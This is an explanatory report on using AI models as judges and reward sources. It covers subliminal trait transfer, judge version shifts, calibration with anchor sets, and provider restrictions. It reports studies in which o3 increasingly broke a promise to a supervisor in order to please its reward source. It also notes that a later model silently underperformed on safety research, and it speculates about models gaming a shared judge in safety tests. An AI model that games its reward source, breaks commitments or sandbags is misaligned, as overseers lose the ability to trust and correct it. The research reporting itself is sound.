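Preference leakage seems to depend largely on style, which people can see in the data. Subliminal learning is stranger because a model acquires another model's trait from data that appears unrelated to that trait.

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment. In one case, they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a student on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes said that cats were its favourite animal. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) has since found it in eight other training tasks, though in a summarisation task a liking for whales passed to the student almost every time and a liking for giraffes never did.

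Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student had to share a base model, so that both started from the same weights. Their theoretical explanation is that, with the same starting weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves its weights towards the teacher's, so it can pick up traits that those outputs never mention.

A judge may be able to pass on a trait through preference labels alone. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral copy of Qwen2.5 7B write number sequences and another copy, told to love a particular animal, supply the preference labels. Training on these labels increased the student model's preference for that animal, and training on reversed labels reduced it. The labels weren't quite what an ordinary judge would produce, because the researchers subtracted a neutral judge's scores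 from the biased judge's before choosing the winners.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used the judge's full score as the reward. The students were two models with one to two billion parameters, and they wrote lists of numbers or invented words. Each student's judge was its own base model with a preference for one animal. Kim and Choi compared each student with a twin whose judge preferred a different animal. In 17 of 46 settings, the students' preferences clearly moved towards their own judges' animals. This shift disappeared when the researchers removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed.

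These effects were small. The animals that students actually named changed in only two settings, which could be chance. Kim and Choi also compared judges told to value being rude, harsh or persuasive with judges told to value being polite, gentle or neutral. By the end of training, the students' descriptions of their own manner had clearly shifted in six of twelve settings, but two of those shifts were away from the judge's preference. The reward was also unusual because it measured the probability the judge assigned to the student's text. Most judges reply with a rating or a verdict, which may contain much less of this hidden signal.

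### What this means for data from another lab

If subliminal learning strictly requires a shared base model, a lab that buys data from a model with a different base faces little risk from it. Some evidence supports this requirement. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction for any of three animal preferences. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of another family, or even from a larger model in the student's own family.

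Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that transfer can occur between different base models. They trained many students on number sequences and measured the effect in those that gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than any control student did. When the teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, the animal's probability rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models' starting weights and the order of their training data both differed, the median was 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, it was 2.5 points, and only 14% of students beat every control.

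Transfer between different models was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, occurring in 26 of 30 pairings. A lab that buys only finished text doesn't get those probabilities. But ordinary prose can contain more information than a list of numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through prose, even though the researchers had filtered it.

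Hidden traits are therefore probably a smaller concern than visible ones in data from another lab's model. The Mistral students in the preference leakage experiment had a different base from GPT-4o and Gemini, but still learned enough of those models' style for the judges to favour them. Hidden traits matter most when a company uses one of its models to train another from the same base, or when groups exchange data from different versions of one open-weight model. A buyer should ask which base model the data came from, because reading the data or searching it for banned words won't reveal this.

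### Learning to please the reward source

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to work out what its reward source will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in OpenAI's o3, using versions saved during one training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

A model that tries to please its reward source is hard to tell from one that does what its developers want, because both usually behave the same way. The researchers separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the reward source favoured finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership favoured honesty, and another copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.

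In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the reward source favours finishing the task | Told that the reward source favours honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The late version mostly did what it believed the reward source wanted, even when it believed the company's leadership wanted the opposite. A test about falsifying reports gave a similar result. In tests of coding style, the reward source's influence also tended to grow during training, while the relative influence of users, leadership and the law changed little.

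Højmark and colleagues caution that this was a single training run with mostly short coding tasks. Training on invented documents may also change more than the intended belief. The o3 model is no longer current, although the researchers cite signs of similar behaviour in newer models.

They did not test a judge that several labs share. Models from different labs could plausibly learn what the same judge scores highly, and then behave well in safety tests mainly because that judge was scoring them. But this assumes that a model learns what a particular judge scores highly, can tell or guess which judge is scoring it, and carries the habit over from coding to safety tests. Nobody appears to have shown any of these for a shared judge.

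A model might instead learn a more general habit of tailoring its answers to whatever judge is scoring it. It would then adapt to a second judge as well, so replacing the shared judge wouldn't help much. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model under different judges, then having every judge and some people score each copy. If each copy did unusually well only under the judge that trained it, using separate judges would offer real protection.

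### Whether good behaviour spreads too

People who favour a common judge can reply that a well-behaved judge will spread its good behaviour in the same ways. Kim and Choi's experiment measured only the difference between students with harsh judges and students with gentle ones, so its results are equally evidence that gentle judges make their students gentler, relative to the others.

Direct evidence also shows benefits. Crowdworkers rated a chatbot as more harmless after Bai and colleagues trained it with AI labels, and Olmo 3 flattered users less when it trained on GPT-4.1's choices than on the cheaper alternative. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, training with the better judge produced lasting gains on HealthBench. Students also don't always copy their teachers' faults. Larger models have outperformed the smaller ones that labelled their data, and in the study that used separate judges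 for training and testing, a student scored 0.771 under the independent judge while its teacher scored 0.577. The researchers suspect that the teacher had learned quirks of the training judge that the student had not.

But most of these results are averages, and a chatbot like lab A's could become safer on average while learning to write harmful stories.

The reply is most convincing when the judge is very accurate. In the best-of-16 example, cutting the variance of the judge's errors from 1 to 0.25 raises the true gain from 1.25 to 1.58, a bigger improvement than adding the second judge. But the judge has to become more accurate as the models improve. If the variance of its errors stays at 1 while the variance of the answers' quality falls to 0.25, the gain measured by the judge's scores is 1.97, but the true gain is 0.39. Safety training may well reach this point, because a model's answers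 differ less in safety as the model improves.

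## What changes when a judge is updated or retired

Teams that want a more accurate judge usually get one by switching to a newer model. The switch can change scores even if the answers stay the same, an effect called version shift. It can follow from four kinds of event, which differ in who makes the decision and who hears about it:

- **Silent change.** The company that runs the model alters it but keeps its name. Users get no notice.
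- **New snapshot.** The maker releases a new version. A team that uses a dated name can choose when to move, while a team that uses an alias moves whenever the maker redirects it.
- **Retirement.** The maker shuts down the old snapshot, so the team has to move and can't go back to check its earlier results.
- **Change of provider.** The team switches to another company's model, perhaps because it is cheaper.

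If many groups share a judge, any of the first three events can affect all of them at about the same time. Their scores then rise or fall together, which looks like a real trend in the models they are testing.

### Silent changes behind one name

An early study, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI had openly released these as different versions. The study therefore didn't test for silent changes. Detecting silent changes takes constant retesting, which used to be expensive. DailyBench ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

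Checking one model every hour with Chauvin and colleagues' method costs about 14 cents a year. The method relies on log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Some services return these for the most likely tokens.

1. Send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities. Repeat this many times.
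2. Do the same at a later date.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period, and take the average absolute difference between the two periods.
4. Shuffle the replies between the two periods many times and recalculate. If the real difference is larger than almost all of the shuffled ones, something has changed.

The averaging is necessary because log probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, partly because a server processes different users' requests together. In tests on small open-weight models, the method could detect a single step of extra training.

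The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints, each one model on one company's service, for more than four months. They used a stricter alarm, which required a jump of at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average. It flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of them were on open-weight models, which other companies host and can alter. Renting an open-weight judge therefore doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same, but running a saved copy does.

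None of the 37 changes was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, so silent changes to OpenAI's models may be rarer than critics fear. The ten companies didn't include Anthropic or Google. Only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, return the log probabilities this test needs, so outsiders can't use it on many popular judges.

The test also can't identify what changed. Two of the hosts, Lambda and Nebius, told the researchers they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. A flagged change might come from new hardware or software and leave every verdict the same, so a team that relies on a judge also needs to test the judge's verdicts.

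### How long a snapshot lasts

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model, though cloud platforms that offer Claude may have different retirement dates. Once a model is retired, requests to it fail. Anthropic also warns that models scheduled for retirement are likely to be less reliable than current ones.

OpenAI has recently given longer notice. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI announced on 18 November 2025 that it would remove chatgpt-4o-latest, and removed it 13 weeks later. In July 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice for a group of older audio models. *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the company's forum, reproduces an email announcing that a larger set of models would shut down over the following three to six months.

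The recommended replacement for chatgpt-4o-latest was gpt-5.1-chat-latest, whose name doesn't specify a fixed version either. Retiring a snapshot can also make it unclear which model an alias refers to. In *Clarification needed*, a user whose dated version of GPT-5 mini was about to be retired asked whether the undated name would keep working, and which model it would then refer to.

Sixty days is enough time to update a product, but peer review can easily take longer. If a reviewer then asks for one more experiment, the judge may be gone. Retirement can also interrupt a study. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used twelve models to score essays in Portuguese and English. During the study, the provider classed Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model and cut off access, so it scored the Portuguese essays but none of the English ones.

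Anthropic acknowledges that retirement deprives researchers of models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make old models available again at some point, but that doesn't help anyone who needs to reproduce a result now.

### Three ways a new version can differ

People often assume that a newer judge will simply be harsher. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, show why one number can't describe the difference. They write a judge's score for an item x as

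s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is a list of the judge's assessments on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight that each criterion gets, and b is a fixed offset. The function g converts the total into a final score, and a higher total always gives a higher score. An update can change b, w or g:

- If b changes, the origin moves. All the scores shift in the same direction and the ranking stays the same. The remedy is to calibrate, which means estimating the shift and adjusting the scores or the pass mark.
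- If the balance of weights in w changes, so does the order. Some pairs of items swap places, and no adjustment that preserves the old ranking can reproduce the new one. The team has to rescore everything with the new judge or keep the old one.
- If g becomes nearly flat, the judge loses resolution. Almost every item gets the same score, which leaves nothing to calibrate. The team shouldn't use the new judge for that task.

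Take five invented answers and a pass mark of 6:

| Answer | Old judge | Origin moved | Order changed | Resolution lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| E | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Passes | A, B, C | A, B | A, C, D | All five |

Lowering the pass mark to 5 fully corrects for the moved origin. The changed order doesn't affect the average or the number of passes, so a team that checked only those would miss that B now fails and D now passes.

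The consequences for training are different. Suppose the five are answers to one prompt in reinforcement learning. Under the old judge, their advantages (scores minus the average) are +3, +1, 0, −1 and −3. If the new judge shifts every score by the same amount, the advantages stay the same. If it changes the order, C gets the largest advantage and B's becomes negative, so the model learns something different. If it gives all five the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

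### Three updates to open-weight judges

Zhang and Yang tested three judge updates on research proposals drawn from machine-learning conference submissions. They ran fixed copies of the weights so that no host could change the models. Forty-eight of the 348 proposals served as anchors, including 12 sound ones and 12 with known flaws. The table covers non-anchor proposals, 220 for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral. Shifts are in standard deviations (SD) of the scores.

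| Update | Average shift | Pairs tied under the new judge | Top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 18% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, not clearly different from zero | 26% | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 86% | 59% |

Newer judges were not reliably harsher. Two later tests on hosted models also gave opposite results. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors by 0.45 SD, while DeepSeek's v4-pro was more lenient than the cheaper v4-flash by 0.42 SD.

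Qwen's update mostly shifted its scores by a constant amount. Gemma's average score changed little, but its ordering of proposals changed, because the new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest third. This was probably an improvement, since Gemma 4 separated sound anchors from flawed ones much more clearly than Gemma 3, and its scores followed human reviewers' soundness ratings more closely than those of any other judge in the study. A team would have good reason to switch to Gemma 4, but couldn't compare its scores directly with Gemma 3's.

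Mistral's updated model distinguished less between proposals than the previous version, giving 93% of them the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one, and the number of defects it listed separated sound anchors from flawed ones, so the failure came when it turned its assessment into a score. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread, and the same model's scores didn't cluster this way when it judged computer code. Results from one prompt and task may therefore be a poor guide to how a judge will score with a different prompt or task.

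The 59% figure for Mistral's top group overstates the effect of the update. The old version was so inconsistent that running it twice replaced 38% of its top group. The new version's top group also depends heavily on how the team breaks ties. Zhang and Yang scored the proposals a second time to separate the effect of the updates from ordinary noise. In that analysis, updating the judge replaced more of the top group than rerunning it did, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 14 for Mistral, and 35 for Gemma. The largest change in ranking came from the update that probably improved the judge.

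### Updates on other general tasks

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested whether upgrading a judge makes it more accurate, as supporters of one common judge would expect. They used four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax, M2 to M2.7. They compared each model with the next larger or newer one in its family on three sets of paired answers, for a total of 18 comparisons.

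Only two comparisons showed a reliable gain in accuracy, both between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. None of the nine MiniMax comparisons showed a reliable gain, and the largest difference was 2.2 percentage points. The tests could have missed gains of that size, so the releases may have brought small improvements. But a team that switched from one MiniMax release to the next would have had to recheck its judge for little or no benefit in accuracy.

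Essay scores moved much more. Sunkavalli had twelve judges score 977 practice essays for Brazil's university entrance exam, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Five pairs of judges differed by one version or generation:

| Update | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
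| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, scores would fall by 13% of the scale even if students wrote equally well. The next update might raise them again, since the two Sonnet updates had opposite effects.

Correlation with human scores would not have revealed this shift, because correlation ignores any constant difference between two sets of scores. It was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all twelve judges, although their average scores differed by up to 219 points. Sunkavalli had predicted that weighted kappa, another common measure, would also stay the same after updates, but it clearly changed in four of the five cases, rising in two and falling in two. Some ordinary quality checks would therefore detect an update, but they wouldn't show how far to correct the scores.

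Updating a judge can change yes-or-no verdicts even more. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had models review papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2027 before it announced its decisions. Each model rated papers from 1 to 4, and a 3 or 4 counted as leaning towards acceptance. Claude Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers, while Opus 5.5 favoured accepting only 10%. Ninety-five papers moved from accept to reject, and none moved the other way. On 60 papers, the share favoured for acceptance fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

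The conference didn't use these model ratings to decide anything, but they show how updating a judge can change its pass rate when its scores lie close to a threshold. The models hardly ever gave a 1 or a 4, so a modest change in severity could turn a 3 into a 2 for a large share of papers. In a separate sample of 57 papers, the two Opus versions' estimates of where each paper ranked among all submissions had a correlation of 0.73, while their acceptance shares differed by 44 percentage points. Much of the ranking therefore stayed the same after the update, but the pass rates weren't comparable.

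Telling the models to accept about 30% of papers didn't help. On a sample of about two dozen papers, Opus 4.6 then favoured accepting 92% and Opus 5.5 still favoured accepting 12%.

To find the source of the change, Guo also removed the scores from each version's reviews and had both versions rate the remaining text. Replacing Opus 4.6's criticism with Opus 5.5's lowered the share of acceptances by 35 percentage points. After a neutral rewrite that kept only the technical criticisms, 24 percentage points of the difference remained. The rewritten Opus 5.5 reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. On 30 papers, GPT-6.1 Sol rated 83% of the newer model's criticisms and 87% of the older one's as supported by the text. The newer judge therefore seems to identify more real faults, which is useful to an author but makes an old pass mark far too strict.

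### Changing to another company's judge

Switching to another provider's judge is usually at least as disruptive as updating the current one. Zhang and Yang found that, on the same 220 proposals, switching between judge families replaced 40% to 77% of the top group, while the three updates replaced 34% to 52%.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested how changing the judge affects chatbot rankings. They had five judges from three companies re-decide 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The comparisons covered nine chatbots, which make 36 possible pairs. The table shows how many pairs each judge ranked in the opposite order from the human voters, calculated from the correlations in the paper.

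| Judge | Correlation with the human ranking (Kendall's tau) | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 of 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 of 36 |

Switching from Haiku to Flash-Lite would have barely changed the ranking, while switching to Luna would have changed it almost completely. This doesn't prove that Luna is a bad judge, because Arena voters may prefer an answer for its style, and the two larger Claude models also agreed with the voters less than Haiku did.

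Han and Kim also tested the common precaution of repeating a result with another company's judge. On 23 pairs with a clear human favourite, Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed with the voters on the same 22, so the second judge added nothing. Haiku and Luna reached the same clear result on only eight of the 23 pairs, and matched the voters on seven of those. A team without human labels can't tell which of these two cases applies to its own judges.

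### How to build and use an anchor set

People who see a judge as an instrument have a good reply to much of this. If a judge's scores have moved, they would measure how far and correct for it, using an anchor set. The basic procedure is simple:

1. Choose items similar to those the judge will score, including clearly good ones, clearly bad ones and ordinary ones. People label them, and the team never changes the items or labels.
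2. Have the current judge score the set several times, and save the results.
3. Rescore the anchors regularly, and whenever a new version appears.
4. Compare the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels with the original gap.

A company that sees its chatbot's scores falling doesn't know whether the chatbot has become worse or the judge has become harsher. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) points out that anchors, which are texts that never change, can identify the cause. The chatbot can't affect the anchors, so if the judge's scores on them change, the judge must have changed.

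The team also has to decide how large a movement should raise the alarm. Retesting for significance after every new score gives chance too many opportunities, and in Li's experiments this common method raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The team starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the judge has become more lenient. With all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, each rescored anchor gives

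gap = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

and multiplies the stake by

1 + λ × (gap − original average gap)

where λ is the size of the bet, which the team chooses before seeing the score. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, and the probability that the stake ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. A second series bets that the judge has become harsher. Raising the alarm when either stake reaches 40 keeps the total risk of a false alarm at or below 5%, however long the monitoring continues.

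Suppose a judge that used to match the human labels exactly, giving a gap of 0.5, now scores every anchor 0.1 too high, which raises the gap to 0.55. With the largest possible bet, λ = 2, each anchor multiplies the stake by 1.1, so the stake passes 40 at the 39th anchor. Real scores are noisier, so detection would usually take longer.

Li tested the method by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge partway through each run, and the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt instead, the method was correct in 110 of 120 runs. A team using the method has to rescore anchors often enough, or the chatbot's monitor may trigger first and wrongly identify the chatbot as the cause.

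For a planned update, Zhang and Yang recommend an audit of about 200 calls to the judges before the new version scores anything important. It asks three questions in order:

1. Does the new judge give more than half of the anchors the same score, or barely separate the sound ones from the flawed ones? If so, don't use it.
2. Do the two versions' rankings agree less than either version agrees with itself on a rerun? If so, rescore everything or keep the old version.
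3. Do the two versions disagree on more than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions? If so, calibrate.

About 24 anchors were enough for judges that worked properly, provided the set included both sound and flawed items. The researchers settled on these thresholds after seeing some of their data, so the two later pairs of hosted models are the fairer test. They concluded that the new judge in both pairs was usable and needed calibration.

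But the team seems to have skipped the second question. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had a rank correlation of 0.85 on the anchors, below each version's correlation with itself (0.89 and 0.92). Taken literally, this audit result meant that the team should have rescored. The three open-weight updates failed the same test, so a pure change of origin may be rare, and teams should expect to rescore after most updates.

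Sunkavalli used resampling to estimate how few anchor essays would be enough just to detect a shift. Scoring 20 essays with both versions would have detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but would often have missed the 19-point change between the two Opus versions. Changes in individual essays' scores had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the update, so the average change over 20 essays has a standard error of about 11 to 23 points. Reliably detecting a 19-point shift took about 100 essays.

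### What calibration can't repair

Calibration works best on averages. With 100 anchor essays, Sunkavalli could reduce the false 133-point fall between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to almost nothing on average, with an error of up to about 13 points in most individual cases. Decisions about single essays improved less. Before calibration, the original Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%, judged against the human scores at a pass mark of 600. Calibration cut wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes to 16%, so the judge was still wrong about roughly a quarter of the essays.

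The same happened between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on Zhang and Yang's proposals, where the two versions disagreed on 33% of pass-or-fail decisions before calibration and 19% after. For Qwen and Gemma, even a straight-line adjustment fitted to all 220 proposals removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores had changed.

Teams can instead set the pass mark by rank, for example by accepting each version's top 30%. Guo found that this made the two Opus versions agree on about 46 of 56 papers, up from 32, but didn't bring either version reliably closer to the human reviewers.

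Anchors also reveal only the kinds of change they cover. If J's maker fixed the fault J has with stories without announcing it, a small random anchor set could easily miss the fix, so the set should include many different types of harm.

Calibration also cannot undo training. If a hosted reward source starts ranking responses differently halfway through a training run, the model will have learned from two different rankings.

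### What a safety result should record

A team can't fix any of this later if it doesn't keep the right records. Dong and colleagues' request for exact versions and retirement dates is a good start, but these studies suggest that a published safety result should include more:

- The judge's dated name, the company that hosted it and the dates of scoring. Chauvin and colleagues detected a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service, but none in any model on OpenAI's own.
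- The full prompt, the settings and the software that sent the requests. When Guo replaced the standing instructions in Claude Code with a single line, the share of papers that Opus 4.6 favoured accepting fell from 82% to 57%.
- The rules for ties, refusals and unreadable replies. Yang and colleagues ran a debate between judges in which an unreadable first verdict counted as a vote for answer A. They hadn't recorded how often this happened, so they couldn't tell how much of the result came from the debate.
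- The judge's raw replies and its scores on an anchor set, with the human labels.
- Every answer that the judge scored.

The last item is the most useful, since a team that still has the answers can score them again with any later judge. Some harmful answers are too dangerous to publish, but the team can keep them privately and rescore them on request. The team should also run the old and new judges on the same answers before the old one is retired, because nobody can measure the difference between them afterwards.

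None of these audits rescored a safety benchmark with successive versions of a judge; Nguyen and colleagues' three sets of jailbreak scores came from different scoring methods. Shifts in safety scores may differ in size from those in essay scoring and peer review. Verdicts on openly harmful answers could be much more stable than opinions about a research paper, but verdicts on borderline answers could shift just as much, especially if a maker has changed what it trains its models to treat as harmful.

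For anyone with saved answers, rescoring 1,000 of them would cost under $10 per version of the judge, at less than a cent per verdict. If people had also labelled a few hundred of those answers, including examples of rare types of harm, the results would show whether a new version was more accurate or only had a different threshold.

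## Who can restrict or withdraw a judge, and whether open weights help

A team can rescore its saved answers only with a judge it can still use. With a hosted model, access depends on the maker's contract, the filters the maker runs around the model, and the maker's government. Since 2025, each has limited somebody's access to Anthropic's models. A stored open-weight judge avoids most of these problems, but it may have learned its standards from a proprietary model.

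### What the contract allows

Customers own the text that Claude writes for them, but Anthropic forbids them to train competing models on it. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* lists what they may build, including tools for sentiment analysis, content categorisation and summarisation. They may not build general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended writing without written permission.

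A group that only uses Claude to score a finished model isn't training anything on Claude's output. Training a small safety classifier on Claude's verdicts is probably within the rules too, since a classifier categorises content. But using the verdicts to reward a general chatbot appears to break the rules. If J in the invented case were Claude, the benchmark could keep using it, but lab A and university B would both need permission for their training.

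The page also prohibits using outputs as "training targets for models". A label is a training target, so on a literal reading Anthropic forbids the same classifiers it permits a few lines earlier.

A court might not enforce such terms. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright law mostly doesn't protect a model's weights or outputs, so a company may have nothing to license. It could sue for breach of contract instead, but federal copyright law can override state-law claims that would recreate copyright where none exists. They think bans on competition are even weaker than bans on harmful use. When they wrote, no developer had sought damages or an injunction over its terms, though some had suspended accounts. They also object that the terms discourage good-faith research, and would rather legislators decide which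 uses are acceptable.

A company can close an account without a court order. Gülen (2025) reports in *Anthropic bans OpenAI from using Claude for training* that Anthropic ended OpenAI's general access to Claude because OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI had also connected its internal tools to Claude to compare Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety. OpenAI called this "industry standard" and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models.

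Anthropic promised that OpenAI would keep access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, a valuable exception with unclear limits. An extract from WIRED's report in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* describes OpenAI testing Claude on prompts about self-harm and defamation, among other things, and then adjusting its own models as needed. A safety test that leads to a better chatbot has arguably helped to develop a competing product. Anthropic decides whether a customer's use falls under the exception, and a small research group would have much less influence over that decision than OpenAI.

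### Limits that users couldn't see

A supplier can also change what a customer gets without closing the account. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, smaller models that screen requests and answers. When a classifier detected content about cybersecurity or about biology and chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

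A fourth safeguard, against "frontier LLM development", worked differently. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the prompt, changing the model's internal activity as it ran, or applying a small amount of extra training. Restricted work included pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and chip design. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

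Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it worried most about developers willing to break them. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's later statement explaining why it had hidden the safeguard. According to the statement, a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, whereas a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false alarms.

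*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* takes these reasons seriously but objects that much technical safety research looks like frontier development, because safety researchers also train models and study their internals. The post's author asked many friends in the field, and almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, so they were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. Users also couldn't report false alarms they never saw, which would make it harder for Anthropic to correct them and for outsiders to notice if the safeguard grew broader.

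Within about a day, Anthropic told Fortune that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, as flagged requests on the other topics already did. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, defends Anthropic's right to restrict this kind of work but calls hiding the restriction a serious mistake.

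The hidden safeguard probably affected few judges, since grading answers has little in common with designing chips. But hidden limits of this kind would be especially hard to detect in a judge. Users may notice that a coding assistant has been weakened when its program fails, whereas a weakened judge still returns a plausible number. An anchor set would reveal the problem only if some of its items triggered the safeguard.

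The visible distillation classifier may matter more to people who use Claude as a reward source, because Anthropic included rubric-based grading in its complaint about DeepSeek. A team whose grading requests look like distillation could end up getting some of its rewards from Opus 4.8.

A model may also hold back without its maker intending it to. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so.

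### When a filter replaces or removes the judge

A safety judge has to read the harmful request as well as the answer. The items that a benchmark on biological or cyber risks most needs to score are therefore the ones most likely to trigger a filter. What happens next depends on how the team connects to the model, as Anthropic explains in the revised system card:

- In the Claude apps, Opus 4.8 takes over automatically and the user receives a notice.
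- Through the programming interface, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason. A developer can choose to have another Claude model answer instead, in which case the response records the switch.
- In some other Claude products the switch is automatic and the user can't turn it off, but the product logs it.

Suppose a benchmark uses Fable 5 to judge 1,000 answers, and 200 of them concern biology or hacking and trigger the filter. Forty of those 200 are harmful, along with 60 of the other 800. Suppose also that Fable 5 would judge every answer correctly if it saw them all, while Opus 4.8 would miss half of the harmful answers among the 200. The published result then depends on what the team does about the filter:

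| Treatment of the 200 flagged answers | Published share of safe answers |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 judges them (no filter) | 90.0% |
| Opus 4.8 judges them | 92.0% |
| The team leaves them out | 92.5% |
| A missing verdict counts as safe | 94.0% |
| A missing verdict counts as unsafe | 74.0% |

Opus 4.8 may judge such answers well, in which case the second row would match the first. But the last three rows don't depend on how well it judges. A paper that reports only "judged by Claude Fable 5" could be describing any of the last four rows.

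In one documented case, a filter removed some of the verdicts of a judge, Opus 4.8. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, studied how 16 models refuse harmful requests, using GPT-5.5 as the judge and checking it against human labels on 100 answers. They gave the same 100 answers to Opus 4.8 to see whether a judge from another company would do as well. Anthropic's service returned no usable verdict on five of them.

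Three of the five blocked items contained the same request for software that secretly mines cryptocurrency. The other two concerned releasing carbon monoxide and attacking a city with drones. In four of the five cases, the chatbot had declined the request, so the filter stopped the judge from confirming good behaviour. The loss was small, and Li and colleagues list every blocked request, which most researchers would not do. But the blocked 5% were not a random sample, so a team that dropped them without saying so would be testing its judge on an easier and less dangerous set.

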